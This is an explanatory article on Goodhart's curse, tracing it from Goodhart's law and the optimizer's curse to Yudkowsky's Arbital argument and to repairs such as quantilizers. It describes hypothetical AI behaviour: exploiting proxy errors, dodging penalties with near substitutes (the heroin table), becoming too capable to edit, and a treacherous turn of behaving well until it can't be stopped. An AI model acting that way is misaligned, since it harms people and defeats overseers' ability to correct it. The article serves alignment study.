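# Goodhart's curse: Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that optimizing a proxy seeks out its errors

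## Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse before the article

Goodhart's curse is a problem that arises when someone pursues a goal by maximizing an imperfect measure of it. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the name. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on the wiki Arbital, argues that a powerful AI maximizing such a measure will tend to find the places where the measure is too high. The name joins two older ideas from outside AI. Goodhart's law comes from monetary economics and concerns what happens to a statistical relationship once a government relies on it to set policy. The optimizer's curse comes from decision analysis, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, and concerns what happens when people choose whichever option has the highest noisy estimate.

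V is the true value of an option, meaning what people really want from it. U is the proxy, the measure or estimate that they actually maximize. Two claims about them are easy to confuse. The modest claim is that the option with the highest U is probably worth less than its U. For example, the restaurant with the best reviews in town is probably a bit worse than its reviews suggest, though it may still be the best restaurant in town. The strong claim is that, under enough optimization, the option with the highest U is worth little or does harm.

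### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart worked at the Bank of England from 1968 to 1985. Around 1970 the Bank asked him to find out whether the demand for money was predictable, meaning whether the amount of money people held in cash and bank accounts moved consistently with incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable for both a narrow definition of money and a broad one that included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank used this finding as one argument for dropping its direct limits on bank lending and relying on interest rates instead.

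Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the relationship for broad money broke down within a couple of years. He puts much of the blame on the new policy itself, which freed banks to compete. They offered such good interest on large deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had just borrowed. Broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, while narrow money behaved as before. Goodhart saw something similar in most developed countries, where the relationship that broke down worst was almost always the one for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its indicator.

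At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he turned this into a remark that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. When he quoted the remark in 1997, he wrote "will collapse" rather than "will tend to collapse".

Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, uses wedding rings to explain the serious point under the joke. Sales of rings in April predict weddings in June and, more loosely, births a year or so later. But suppose a government that wants fewer births restricts the sale of rings. Couples will marry without rings, or have children without marrying, and the correlation will vanish, because it depended on how people behaved when nobody was interfering with ring sales. The economist Robert Lucas made a closely related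 argument, now known as the Lucas critique, that relationships estimated under one policy cannot predict the results of another because people adjust to the change. Lucas thought forecasters could solve this problem by modeling the adjustment, but Goodhart's one-liner includes no such exception.

The best-known wording came later, in *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is a different claim from Goodhart's. His sentence concerns a relationship between two things, such as the money supply and national income, where a government can act on one in the hope of changing the other. The slogan mentions only the measure, and taken literally it is false. Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, gives two counterexamples. A thermostat both measures and targets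 a room's temperature, and the temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat is there to control. The number of smallpox infections is also a very good measure of progress for anyone trying to eliminate smallpox. Goodhart's cases go wrong because the target is a stand-in for something else, so the law doesn't apply if U and V are the same thing.

Both of Arbital's examples involve proxies. Suppose a regulator requires banks to hold capital reserves of 3%, under some exact definition. Accountants will rearrange balance sheets to make the legal figure as high as possible, which will make it a much worse guide to whether a bank is sound. IBM once paid its programmers per line of code. Line counts were already a poor guide to productivity, and paying by the line made them worse, since a programmer can write ten lines where three would do.

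In these two cases, somebody gains from the gap between U and V and works to widen it. The optimizer's curse can occur without such a person, whenever someone makes honest errors in estimating their options and habitually chooses the one with the highest estimate.

### From the winner's curse to the optimizer's curse

The simplest case is the "winner's curse" in auctions, which Thaler (1988) traces to a 1971 description by Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield. Several companies bid for the right to drill on the same piece of land, and each relies on its own experts to estimate what the oil is worth. Even if the experts are right on average, the highest bidder is likely to be a company whose experts overestimated the oil's value.

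In Arbital's simplified version, an item is worth $10 to everybody, and each bidder offers $10 plus a random error that is as likely to be $2 too high as $2 too low. Bidders are right on average, but winners bid too high on average because the auction selects the highest bid. If we learn that Alice won, we should conclude that she probably overbid. According to *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, the problem grows with the uncertainty about the item's value and with the number of bidders.

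James Smith and Robert Winkler, of Duke University, extended the point from auctions to decisions in general in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). They imagine a decision maker who commissions a study of each option and takes the one with the highest estimate. Here V is the value a study with unlimited time, money and computing power would give, and U is the estimate from a $50,000 consulting job. (Smith and Winkler themselves use V for the estimate.) Even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero before any selection, the decision maker should expect to be disappointed.

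The proof is short. Call the option with the highest estimate "chosen" and the truly best option "best".

- U(chosen) is at least as high as U(best), since the decision maker took the highest estimate.
- U(best) is on average equal to V(best), since the estimates are unbiased.
- V(best) is at least as high as V(chosen), since nothing is better than the best.

Put together:

average of U(chosen) ≥ V(best) ≥ average of V(chosen)

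So the winning estimate is, on average, at least as high as the true value of the chosen option. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) notes that the two averages are equal only if the truly best option is certain to get the highest estimate. If a worse option might get the highest estimate, the decision maker will on average be disappointed, even if every individual estimate is unbiased.

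How disappointed? Smith and Winkler start with three options that are all worth exactly zero. The errors are independent and follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision maker expects 0.85 and gets nothing. With more options the figure rises:

| Number of equally good options | Average disappointment, in standard deviations of the error |
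|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

Smith and Winkler's figures stop at ten options, and the last two rows are standard results for the normal distribution. If all the errors are normal with the same spread, disappointment grows slowly with the number of options. Going from ten options to a million only about triples it.

Options of equal value are also the worst case, because no estimate could tell them apart. The effect is weaker when one option is clearly better. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with true values a fixed distance apart, but an error made the effect fade much too quickly as the gap widened. Smith and Winkler (2007) published corrected figures after a consultant, Tim Nieman, spotted the mistake. When the options are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 printed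 in the original paper, and the decision maker picks the right option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, the disappointment falls to 0.07 and the choice is right 98% of the time. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) still reproduces the original page with the incorrect figures.

Shared errors weaken the curse too. Suppose a company is comparing several ways to develop one oil field, and every estimate relies on the same guess about how much oil the field holds. If the guess is too high, every plan looks too good by a similar amount, and the ranking hardly changes. Smith and Winkler give an example with two equally good options, each equally likely to get a high or a low estimate. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is high, and the decision maker will choose that option. If the errors always move together, the chance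 is 50%, and the average disappointment is zero.

So far, all of this supports only the modest claim. In a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the curse is an over-optimistic forecast and need not involve a bad decision. If all three options are worthless, it doesn't matter which one is picked. If the errors are all the same size and there is no other information, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet.

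### When some estimates are much worse than others

The outcome changes when the errors differ in size. Arbital's example has ten possible actions. Five are really worth $10 each, and their estimates have errors with a standard deviation of $2. The other five are really worth −$20 each, and their estimates have errors with a standard deviation of $100. The article concludes that the agent will probably pick one of the bad five. The arithmetic that follows works through the example and is not in the article.

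The largest of five errors averages 1.16 standard deviations, so the highest estimate among the good actions averages about $12.3 (10 plus 1.16 times 2), and the highest among the bad actions averages about $96 (−20 plus 1.16 times 100). A good action has the highest estimate overall only if all five bad estimates fall below about $12, which happens roughly one time in ten. An agent that follows the highest estimate therefore picks a bad action about 90% of the time and loses about $17 on average, even though five actions worth $10 each are available.

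This is a bad decision as well as a bad forecast, even with only ten options. Uneven noise causes the problem. When one group of estimates is far less reliable than another, the highest estimate will usually come from the less reliable group, whatever its options are worth.

Smith and Winkler proposed a remedy, which they call "disciplined skepticism". Before looking at the estimates, the decision maker writes down a prior: a probability distribution for how good options of this kind tend to be. Each estimate then counts as evidence of a certain reliability, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, combines it with the prior. The decision maker ranks the options by the averages that come out. If the prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and the error has standard deviation e, the adjustment is a single multiplication:

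adjusted estimate = U × s² / (s² + e²)

A precise estimate barely moves. A noisy one shrinks most of the way to zero.

With an illustrative prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 20, the multiplier for the bad actions is 400/10,400, or about 0.04, which shrinks the $96 to $3.7. The multiplier for the good actions is 400/404, which shrinks $12.3 only to $12.2. By this arithmetic, a good action now wins more than 99% of the time.

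Whenever the prior and the error sizes are correct, choosing by the adjusted estimates makes the average disappointment exactly zero. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* explains that the adjusted estimate is already the average true value given all the estimates, and that the choice depends only on the estimates, so choosing cannot add a bias. Choices based on adjusted estimates are also at least as good, on average, as choices based on unadjusted ones.

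The method depends on knowing these probability distributions, and Ben-Haim asks in his lecture notes where they come from. Smith and Winkler accept the requirement. In a passage quoted in Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011), they write that proper adjustment requires understanding how uncertain the estimates and the true values are. Arbital's stronger objection is that a search over a very wide space of options will tend to find and exploit any large flaw in the prior or the error sizes.

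In the case of the ten actions, for example, if somebody records the error on the bad actions as 10 when it is really 100, the multiplier becomes 400/500, or 0.8.

| | Best-looking $10 action | Best-looking −$20 action |
|---|---|---|
| Raw estimate | 12.3 | 96 |
| Adjusted, with the correct error sizes | 12.2 | 3.7 |
| Adjusted, with 100 recorded as 10 | 12.2 | 77 |

A bad action again wins about 89% of the time, which is hardly better than with no adjustment. Even if the recorded error size is wrong for only one bad action, rather than all five, and right for the other nine actions, that one action still wins more than a third of the time.

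The remedy is still worth using, because losing a third of the time is much better than losing 90% of the time. But it is only as good as its worst entry, and a longer list of options has more entries that could be wrong. The options don't have to be written out as a list. The article points out that a program that improves a plan by small steps, always moving in whichever direction raises the estimate, is also selecting among a huge number of plans, and it will climb towards upward errors just as it climbs towards real improvements.

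Arbital gives four conditions, any one of which would let an agent reason effectively about a large space of options. The agent could have a good prior over how valuable the options are and also know how noisy its estimates are. Its estimates could be very precise. Its errors could be mostly shared across options, as in the oil field, with little independent noise. Or the best options could be better than the rest by more than the uncertainty in the estimates. That last condition gets harder to meet as the search widens. Among three options, a lead of three standard deviations produced the right choice 98% of the time. Among a million worthless options, the highest estimate averages 4.9 standard deviations, so an agent would still pick one of them almost half the time over an option that was truly five standard deviations better.

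## The Arbital article's claim and the failures it helps explain

Arbital's founders hoped it would replace Wikipedia, but it didn't, and the project ended in 2017. By then it held a large body of writing on mathematics and on AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what people want. Yudkowsky wrote roughly 250,000 words for it, mostly on alignment. In the site's last years nobody could log in, and its pages loaded slowly or not at all. On 20 February 2025, RobertM, a developer at the online forum LessWrong, and three colleagues announced in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* that they had moved Arbital's public pages to the forum.

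*Goodhart's Curse* is undated, but the LessWrong team dates Arbital's alignment pages to about 2015 to 2017. The article appeared no later than 24 September 2017, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2017), which Yudkowsky co-founded, listed a reply to it among its research updates. The reply was *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, by the MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant.

### From true values to upward errors

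The argument starts with people who have true values V and want a powerful AI to pursue them. They try to teach it these values, perhaps by training it on labeled examples, and the AI ends up with a utility function U, a rule that gives every outcome a score. The AI then searches for the outcome with the highest score.

An option's U is its V plus the error, U − V. An option can score highly because it is good, because U overrates it, or both, so a search for high scores tends to find options that are both good and overrated. In Garrabrant's simplest case, V and the error are independent and follow bell curves of the same width centered on zero. An option with a U of 6 then has an average V of 3 and an average error of 3. Picking the highest U is still the best anyone can do without seeing V, so this step supports only the modest claim.

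Arbital adds that the search will especially favor places where the teaching "worked poorly or ran into a snag". An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the teaching went badly for 1% of the options, and their errors have a standard deviation of 3. Errors on the other 99% have a standard deviation of 1, as do the true values of all options, and all errors and true values average zero. The badly taught group makes up only 1% of the options with a U above 0, but 9% of those above 3 and 96% of those above 6.

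A badly taught option with a U of 6 is worth only 0.6 on average, but that is still better than a random pick. This step leads to harm only if the badly taught options are also mostly bad, like the noisy −$20 actions in Arbital's example of ten actions.

A more capable AI searches more options, so it might reach a score of 6 where a weaker one would have stopped at 3. The Arbital article therefore predicts that the curse will get worse as AI improves, because a better search finds smaller loopholes.

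Gradient ascent, the step-by-step search described earlier, has the same weakness. The slope of U is the slope of V plus the slope of the error, so a step can raise U because V rises, because the error rises, or both. *On "Conditions for Goodhart's curse"* (Mind, 2017), a reader's comment on the article, compares this with adversarial examples. These are inputs, such as images, that somebody has adjusted, usually by following the gradient, until a neural network gets them wrong. Picking the best of many random candidates is a cruder search for the same kind of mistake.

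The genie in the Arbital article is neutral. It looks for very high U, and it ends up in loopholes because very high U is often found there. An evil genie, by contrast, would know what the wisher meant and look for a way to grant the words while spoiling the wish. The argument doesn't depend on malice, so objecting that a machine would have no reason to be spiteful doesn't answer it.

The Arbital article also compares alignment to building rockets, where enormous pressures break things that would hold up in less demanding kinds of engineering. The comparison is fair to a point, because an error in U that never mattered to a weak AI may matter a great deal to one that searches trillions of plans. But it doesn't show which errors will matter, or how badly.

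### Random errors and fixed flaws

Smith and Winkler's theorem doesn't quite match this argument, because it treats errors as random draws, one for each option, while an AI's utility function U is fixed once training is over. If U rates tiny plastic smiles above happy people, it will do so every time. What does it mean, then, to suppose, as Arbital does, that U is "locally an unbiased estimator of V"?

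It could mean that the errors would average out if the programmers repeated the whole teaching process many times with fresh data. Each run would produce a different version of U, and these versions would rate each option correctly on average. Smith and Winkler's proof would then apply unchanged, because it only needs each option's estimate to be right on average, and the modest claim would follow. But this is a strong assumption. If the programmers teach happiness by showing pictures of smiles, that flaw will recur in every run and won't average out.

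It could also mean that the errors of a single U average out over the options, in which case even the modest claim doesn't follow. Suppose two options are worth 10 and 0, and U scores them 9 and 1. The errors are −1 and +1, which average zero, but the AI picks the first option, which U underrates.

One thing does hold for any fixed U, with no randomness at all. As in Smith and Winkler's proof, U(chosen) is at least as high as U(best). Writing each U as V plus its error and rearranging gives:

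error(chosen) − error(best) ≥ V(best) − V(chosen)

If the AI picks something $100 worse than the best available option, U must overrate that choice by at least $100 more than it overrates the best one. A large loss therefore requires a large error in U's rating of the chosen option, the best option, or both. We can't tell from the algebra whether U has such errors.

Garrabrant's reply includes a fixed U that does have one. U is a whole number from 0 to 1,000, with every value equally common. V is equal to U, except that when U is 1,000, V is 0. Over all the options the two are almost perfectly correlated, since there is only one flaw among 1,001 values. Now let an agent draw options at random and keep the one with the highest U. The averages below follow from Garrabrant's rule:

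| Options drawn | Average V of the option kept |
|---|---|
| 10 | 900 |
| 100 | 895 |
| 1,000 | 367 |
| 10,000 | less than 1 |

This example illustrates the strong claim: a little search works very well, but a lot of search leaves the agent with a V of 0. The result depends entirely on where the flaw is. If V dropped to 0 at a U of 500 instead, more search would only help, because the agent would soon always find something better than the flawed option.

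*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues for a general form of the strong claim: under strong optimization, what developers want can become negatively correlated with the proxy and can even fall without limit, and this is plausibly the default. Believing this requires some reason to expect the flaws in U to lie near the top of its range. Other Arbital pages offer such reasons.

### Edge instantiation

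*Edge instantiation*, an Arbital page on LessWrong that Yudkowsky last edited in March 2016, argues that the highest-scoring solution to a problem tends to be a weird extreme. Its main example is based on a suggestion by Bill Hibbard to give AIs the goal of making humans smile. The AI would learn what smiles are from pictures, and the hope was that it would make people happy. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would fill the reachable universe with molecular smiley faces.

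The faces are molecular because the goal doesn't specify their size and the AI has a limited amount of matter. If it has M grams and each face takes m grams, it can make M/m faces, so it gets the most smiles by making m as small as possible.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has pointed out that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push unconstrained features to extreme values. The universe with the most paperclips contains no humans, and an AI that maximized human safety would reduce human freedom to zero. This is worse than ambiguity, because a maximizer will systematically pick an extreme example of a smile, whereas an AI might pick an odd example by bad luck if "smile" were merely vague.

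The other example is the Sorcerer's Apprentice. Someone tells an AI to fill a cauldron, with about four buckets of water in mind, and it floods the workshop. In the crudest version, U rises with the amount of water touching the inside of the cauldron, so 4,000 buckets score higher than four. The programmers then forbid the AI to move more than 50 kilograms of material. It moves less than that to build other agents, which build more agents and flood the workshop.

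So the programmers switch to a score of 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets and 0 if it doesn't. Water beyond four buckets no longer raises the score, but the AI can still raise its expected score by making a full cauldron more likely. If it can increase the chance from 99.9% to 99.99%, it will, and one way is to make helpers that keep refilling the cauldron in case something goes wrong.

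The prediction depends on two assumptions. The first is that an intelligent system won't pursue what people meant unless somebody builds it to, which follows from what Yudkowsky calls the orthogonality thesis. The second is that human values are complicated. If they were simple, programmers could write them down in full, and the most extreme solution would also be the best one.

Arbital's *Context disaster* calls edge instantiation a special case of Goodhart's curse. This is true only on a broad reading of the curse, where any gap between U and V counts as an error. With the yes-or-no score, U contains no noise, and the AI is right about whether the cauldron is full. It floods the workshop because U doesn't include the state of the floor. U does diverge upward from V in a flooded workshop, but it is Russell's point about unconstrained features that predicts the flood. Edge instantiation would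 therefore be a problem even without random errors.

Goodhart's curse also helps explain failures that occur when programmers try to include everything that matters. Suppose they teach the AI about floors, freedom and the proper size of a face, and it learns each slightly imperfectly. No feature is completely unconstrained, but a wide search will still favor plans that score well because of whatever the AI learned worst.

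### Nearest unblocked strategy

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains why the natural response to a flooded workshop, forbidding flooding, may lead to an endless series of bans. In its example, programmers give an AI the goal of human happiness, and at first it organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it gets smarter, giving people heroin becomes an option. The programmers can see its plans and can still edit its utility function, so they add a 100-point penalty for administering heroin. Each time the AI improves or recalculates, a new plan scores highest.

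| The AI's best-scoring plan | What the programmers penalize |
|---|---|
| Give people heroin | The AI giving humans heroin |
| Give people cocaine | Each drug on the list of prohibited drugs |
| Develop a new happiness drug that isn't on the list | The AI forcing any psychoactive drug on people |
| Build a separate system to administer heroin | Any machine forcing heroin on people |
| Pay humans to administer it | Anyone giving people happiness drugs against their will |
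| Run an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use | AIs persuading humans to use drugs |
| Alter human brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates | Nothing, because the AI is now too capable for anyone to edit it against its will |

After the sixth penalty, the AI goes back to taking out the garbage and all seems well, until it notices the last option.

In Arbital's notation, the AI has preferences Uᵢ on round i, and Xᵢ is the plan that scores best under them. The programmers dislike Xᵢ and add a penalty Pᵢ, which turns Uᵢ into Uᵢ₊₁. The best plan under Uᵢ₊₁ looks acceptable at first. Then new plans become available, and the best of them, Xᵢ₊₁, is very similar to Xᵢ, with just enough changed to avoid Pᵢ. If Xᵢ involves heroin, for example, it scored well because heroin produces the brain states that U rewards. The penalty leaves that reward in place, so other plans that produce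 the same brain states move up the ranking.

The Arbital article predicts this only under certain conditions. The AI must choose plans by their consequences, or by some other search that can land on a close substitute. Its world must also be too rich for anyone to list all the substitutes. In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, a programmer who bans the center square can check the whole board and see that no other square is a close substitute. Finally, the programmers must be unable to specify exactly what they value. Chess is rich enough to baffle its players, but a chess program doesn't need endless patches because the rules define a win exactly.

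The heroin story is invented. As evidence from real life, Arbital offers a parallel with people who follow only the letter of the law. After lawmakers ban a profitable scheme, a near copy that is barely legal often replaces it. Arbital concedes that people obeying laws are a poor analogy for algorithms.

The story also assumes that the AI never works out from six corrections what the programmers are objecting to, though a person would. Arbital's answer is that people find such instructions simple because their own minds have already handled the complexity. "Poisonous" is one word, but the set of molecules it covers is very complicated, and what "low-value" covers is far more complicated, so a handful of labeled examples is unlikely to identify it. That seems right for a handful, but Arbital gives no estimate of how many would be enough, and the argument depends heavily on that number. Paul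 Christiano, commenting on the page, doubted that reasonable developers would build an AI this way.

Goodhart's curse explains why the AI finds the gaps in the penalties. The penalties are part of U, so U overrates any plan that a penalty should cover but doesn't. The programmers wrote each penalty after looking at the plans the AI had produced so far, and a wider search will favor plans they haven't seen. The heroin example adds a guess that the next failure will be close to the previous one, which the curse alone doesn't imply.

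### Context disaster

Throughout the heroin story, the programmers have reason to think they are making progress. Arbital uses "context disaster" for any case where an AI behaves well during development and then badly once it is smarter or has more freedom. The LessWrong team notes that people would now call this "misgeneralization". Arbital compares the problem to drawing balls from a barrel. Random draws from one barrel support statistical guarantees about later draws from that barrel, but not from a different one. In this analogy, a weak AI and a powerful AI are different barrels.

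Arbital sets the zero point of V at the outcome of never running the AI. Let Π₁ be the narrow set of plans open to the AI in development, and Π₂ the wider set open to it later. The disaster is then:

V(plan in Π₁ with the highest U) > 0

V(plan in Π₂ with the highest U) < 0

U is the same function in both lines. At first, an AI that maximizes smiles might have no better way to get them than doing its job well. Later it could stretch people's mouths with steel fingers, give them heroin or overwrite galaxies with smiley faces. Nothing inside the AI has to break or change for this to happen.

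Arbital lists the curse among the reasons for the reversal, since a wider set of plans contains larger upward errors. This is a weak reason by itself, because when the errors are normally distributed with the same spread, disappointment grows slowly and V keeps rising along with U. For V to go from positive to negative, the new plans have to include a bad plan that scores higher on U than all the good ones, like Garrabrant's option 1,000, and edge instantiation is the better argument for expecting such a plan.

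Some context disasters don't involve the curse. For example, more computing power might lead an AI to consider stranger hypotheses, until tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs dominate its decisions. Arbital also discusses what Nick Bostrom called a "treacherous turn", in which an AI realizes that its goals differ from its programmers' goals and behaves well until they can no longer stop it. While it behaves well, the AI already expects an outcome that its programmers would hate. In an ordinary case of "more options, more problems", the AI and the programmers both expect good results at first, and they are right about the short run.

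This affects how much safety testing can achieve. John Danaher raised the objection to AI catastrophe scenarios that developers could test an AI in a constrained environment and release it only if it behaved well. Yudkowsky replied with an analogy. Suppose someone promises you a billion dollars on Wednesday, but the deal would let them steal ten billion from you if they are a con man. Asking them for five-dollar bills on Tuesday wouldn't show whether they are honest, because a con man would hand those over too.

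The reply works against a deceptive AI, but the neutral genie has no plan to hide, so it will choose the bad option as soon as a test puts that option within its reach. But the testers must either think of the option themselves or give the AI enough freedom to find it.

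## Proposed repairs and the article's doubts about them

### Treating U as an estimate

The neutral genie pursues U because it has no other goal. An obvious repair is to tell the AI that U is only an estimate of what people want, so that it corrects U as it learns more about them. On Arbital, Yudkowsky agrees that anyone would want this, but says the programmers must then define exactly what U estimates. Nobody knows how to write V down, so they have to use some formal definition, which the article calls T, and hope that it amounts to V. For example, T could be whatever a certain procedure would conclude from a complete scan of human brains.

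The AI's error then has two parts:

U − V = (U − T) + (T − V)

Suppose a plan scores 9 on U and 7 on T but is really worth 2. As the AI learns more about T, it lowers the plan's U score to 7. The other 5 points of error are in T itself, so learning more about T doesn't remove them. A smarter AI will make fewer mistakes about T, but it will also search more plans, including more that T overrates.

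Roger Dearnaley, who writes about alignment on LessWrong, argues in *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner (my Case for Less Doom)* (2023) that any AI able to do scientific research must already cope with the optimizer's curse. Research involves weighing several theories at once, noticing where each one stops being reliable, and choosing experiments that are reasonably safe whichever theory is right. An AI that always trusted its most optimistic estimate would be bad at this.

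This example is adapted from another of Dearnaley's 2023 essays, with smaller numbers. Plan A is certainly worth 1. Plan B is worth 12 if the AI's main theory is right, which it considers 99% likely, and −990 if a rival theory is right. B is worth 1.98 on average, so an AI that looks only at averages will choose B. But if the rival theory's probability should have been 1.1% instead of 1%, B's average drops to 0.98 and A is better. Dearnaley would have the AI rank plans by a pessimistic estimate, choose A, and look for a safe way to test the rival theory that uses few resources. The more plans the AI compares, the more pessimistic it should be. For 500,000 plans with independent errors, he suggests ranking each by the value that the AI is 99.9999% sure it will exceed.

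This is a good answer to errors in U − T, but it does less about T − V. Dearnaley limits his argument to AIs that learn human values, and he expects disaster from any AI with a hand-written utility function. He would also have the AI treat the meaning of "human values" as one more uncertain theory, which moves some of the error in T − V into U − T. But the AI still needs a rule for what counts as evidence for one meaning over another. That rule is now part of T, and an AI that follows a bad rule perfectly isn't making a scientific mistake.

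### Moral uncertainty and risk aversion

Pessimism could also protect people from errors in T, if the AI happened to be uncertain where T was wrong. This is the hope behind "moral uncertainty", in which the AI keeps a probability distribution over possible utility functions and avoids plans that might be terrible. For instance, if it learns T from labeled examples, the plans that U gets wrong may be ones the programmers forgot to cover, and the AI should detect that it has little information about them.

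However, the AI's uncertainty about T is now also a proxy for the real gap between U and V. A wide search will favor plans where the AI is surer than it should be. The AI might have misjudged how well it knows T, or it might know T very well where T is far from V.

Yudkowsky's example shows how the protection can disappear. The programmers define human values in terms of human brains in some particular way. At first the AI knows little about brains, so it is unsure about T. People's behavior comes from their brains, so the AI treats what they say as evidence and listens when they warn it that killing the housecat is bad. Later it scans a brain with molecular nanotechnology and settles every question about T. Under the programmers' definition, the best outcome is to feed people heroin, because that is what their brains "maximally want".

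Suppose the AI scores each plan as its estimated value minus twice its uncertainty. Before the scan, it might estimate the heroin plan at 10 with an uncertainty of 8, for a score of −6, which is worse than doing nothing. After the scan, the estimate is still 10 but the uncertainty is 0, so the score is 10. T was wrong all along, and only the AI's uncertainty had kept it from choosing heroin. When people shout "stop!", the AI hears them but learns nothing about T that it didn't learn from the scan.

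Yudkowsky sees a dilemma in choosing a T that even a superintelligence could never be certain about. If no evidence can settle the question, then a shout of "stop!" isn't strong evidence either, so the AI will again ignore it. The programmers could instead rely on caution alone, making the AI avoid anything that looks bad under a very broad range of possible values. But an AI cautious enough to avoid every real danger might never act at all. Its programmers would be tempted to switch off the caution in cases that seemed safe, and the search would then find the flaws in their definition of "safe".

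The first half of the dilemma is slightly oversimplified. Evidence can be useful without settling a question, and an AI might learn something from people's reaction to each new plan while remaining unsure about their values in general. The worry about paralysis is harder to dismiss. A recent proposal addresses it by having somebody else act when the AI won't.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, describe an agent whose real rewards always lie between 0 and 1 but which believes that a reward of −L, a large loss, is possible. Once the agent is used to high rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. If L is 100 and the agent already earns 0.9, a scheme that promises 1 is worth trying only if the chance of the large loss is below about one in a thousand. When the value it expects falls to −1 or lower, the agent hands control to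 a trusted mentor, which could be a person or another AI. It also hands over control at random times to learn from its mentors. The chance of a random handover at any step is 10% after a thousand steps and 1% after a million.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, in the long run, this agent does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost all steps. They also prove that if a short computer program could recognize a kind of event, the agent's own optimizing will never cause such an event before a mentor does. For example, if no mentor ever gave anyone heroin, the agent wouldn't either, provided that a short program could recognize the act. This protection remains after the agent becomes certain about its reward. But the agent is a mathematical ideal that no computer could run exactly, it needs safe mentors, and the proof doesn't show that it will do better than they do. The guarantee also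 doesn't cover harms that take a long program to recognize.

### Mild optimization and conservative strategies

A cautious AI may still search as hard as it can for the best cautious plan. Mild optimization means searching less hard. Arbital's *Mild optimization* gives the example of an AI asked to paint one car pink. It paints the car and stops, without trying to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score.

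Telling the AI to accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of getting the car painted doesn't rule out extreme plans. The rule allows a sensible plan, but it also allows one that uses a galaxy's worth of resources to reach 99.999999%. It even allows the AI to build a second AI that maximizes the chance of success, since that would probably get the car painted.

The researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a more careful design called a quantilizer. It starts from a trusted distribution of plans, such as those a competent person might choose, and picks at random from the top fraction q, ranked by U. If q is 1%, no plan can become more than 100 times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. So if a person would choose a disastrous plan once in 100,000 tries, the quantilizer will choose one at most once in 1,000, even if U ranks every disastrous plan in the top 1%. In general, the expected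 harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. A maximizer has no such limit and will choose a disastrous plan every time if that plan has the highest U.

An example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes it possible to compare different amounts of optimization. A system gives one of three answers, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the proxy scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the rare third answer looks best and is actually the worst. The paper doesn't discuss quantilizers at this point, but the results for one follow from its numbers:

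| Quantilizer picks from | Chance of the worst answer | Average V |
|---|---|---|
| All answers (no optimization) | 2% | 0.74 |
| Top 50% | 4% | 0.88 |
| Top 10% | 20% | 0.80 |
| Top 5% | 40% | 0.70 |
| Top 2% or less | 100% | 0.40 |

In this example, a little optimization is better than none, but a lot is much worse. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a similar result in a more general model, where limiting an AI's capabilities by the right amount both prevents catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. But the right amount in the example depends on how common the overrated answer is, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance.

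Even a little optimization can reduce the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares several ways of optimizing a proxy in a small artificial problem where the true reward starts at 0.31. With one proxy, a method that can move only a limited distance from the starting distribution raises the true reward to 0.60. With another proxy that has a severe error near the starting point, the same method can lower the true reward to 0.04 while the proxy score is 0.87.

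*MONA* (2025), a paper on preventing AIs from gaming their rewards, also gives the difficulty of judging what is "good enough" as the main shortcoming of quantilizers. Jeremy Gillen proposed an answer in January 2023: measure how reliable the proxy is on ordinary plans, and let that decide how hard the AI optimizes. Taylor had already worked out a simpler version. Suppose U and V differ by at most k on average across the trusted distribution. A quantilizer can make that difference at most 1/q times larger, so:

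average V ≥ average U − k/q

For example, suppose that U is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the trusted distribution. The top fraction q then has an average U of 1 − q/2, and the guaranteed average V is 1 − q/2 − k/q, which is highest when q is the square root of 2k. If k is 0.02, the AI should pick from the top 20%, which guarantees an average V of at least 0.8. If the proxy is more accurate and k is 0.005, the AI can optimize harder by picking from the top 10%, and the guarantee rises to 0.9.

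Gillen's version gives the AI a range of possible utility functions instead of a single U, and measures how well this range fits people's true values on ordinary plans. It also sometimes avoids the very top of the ranking, where the estimates are noisiest.

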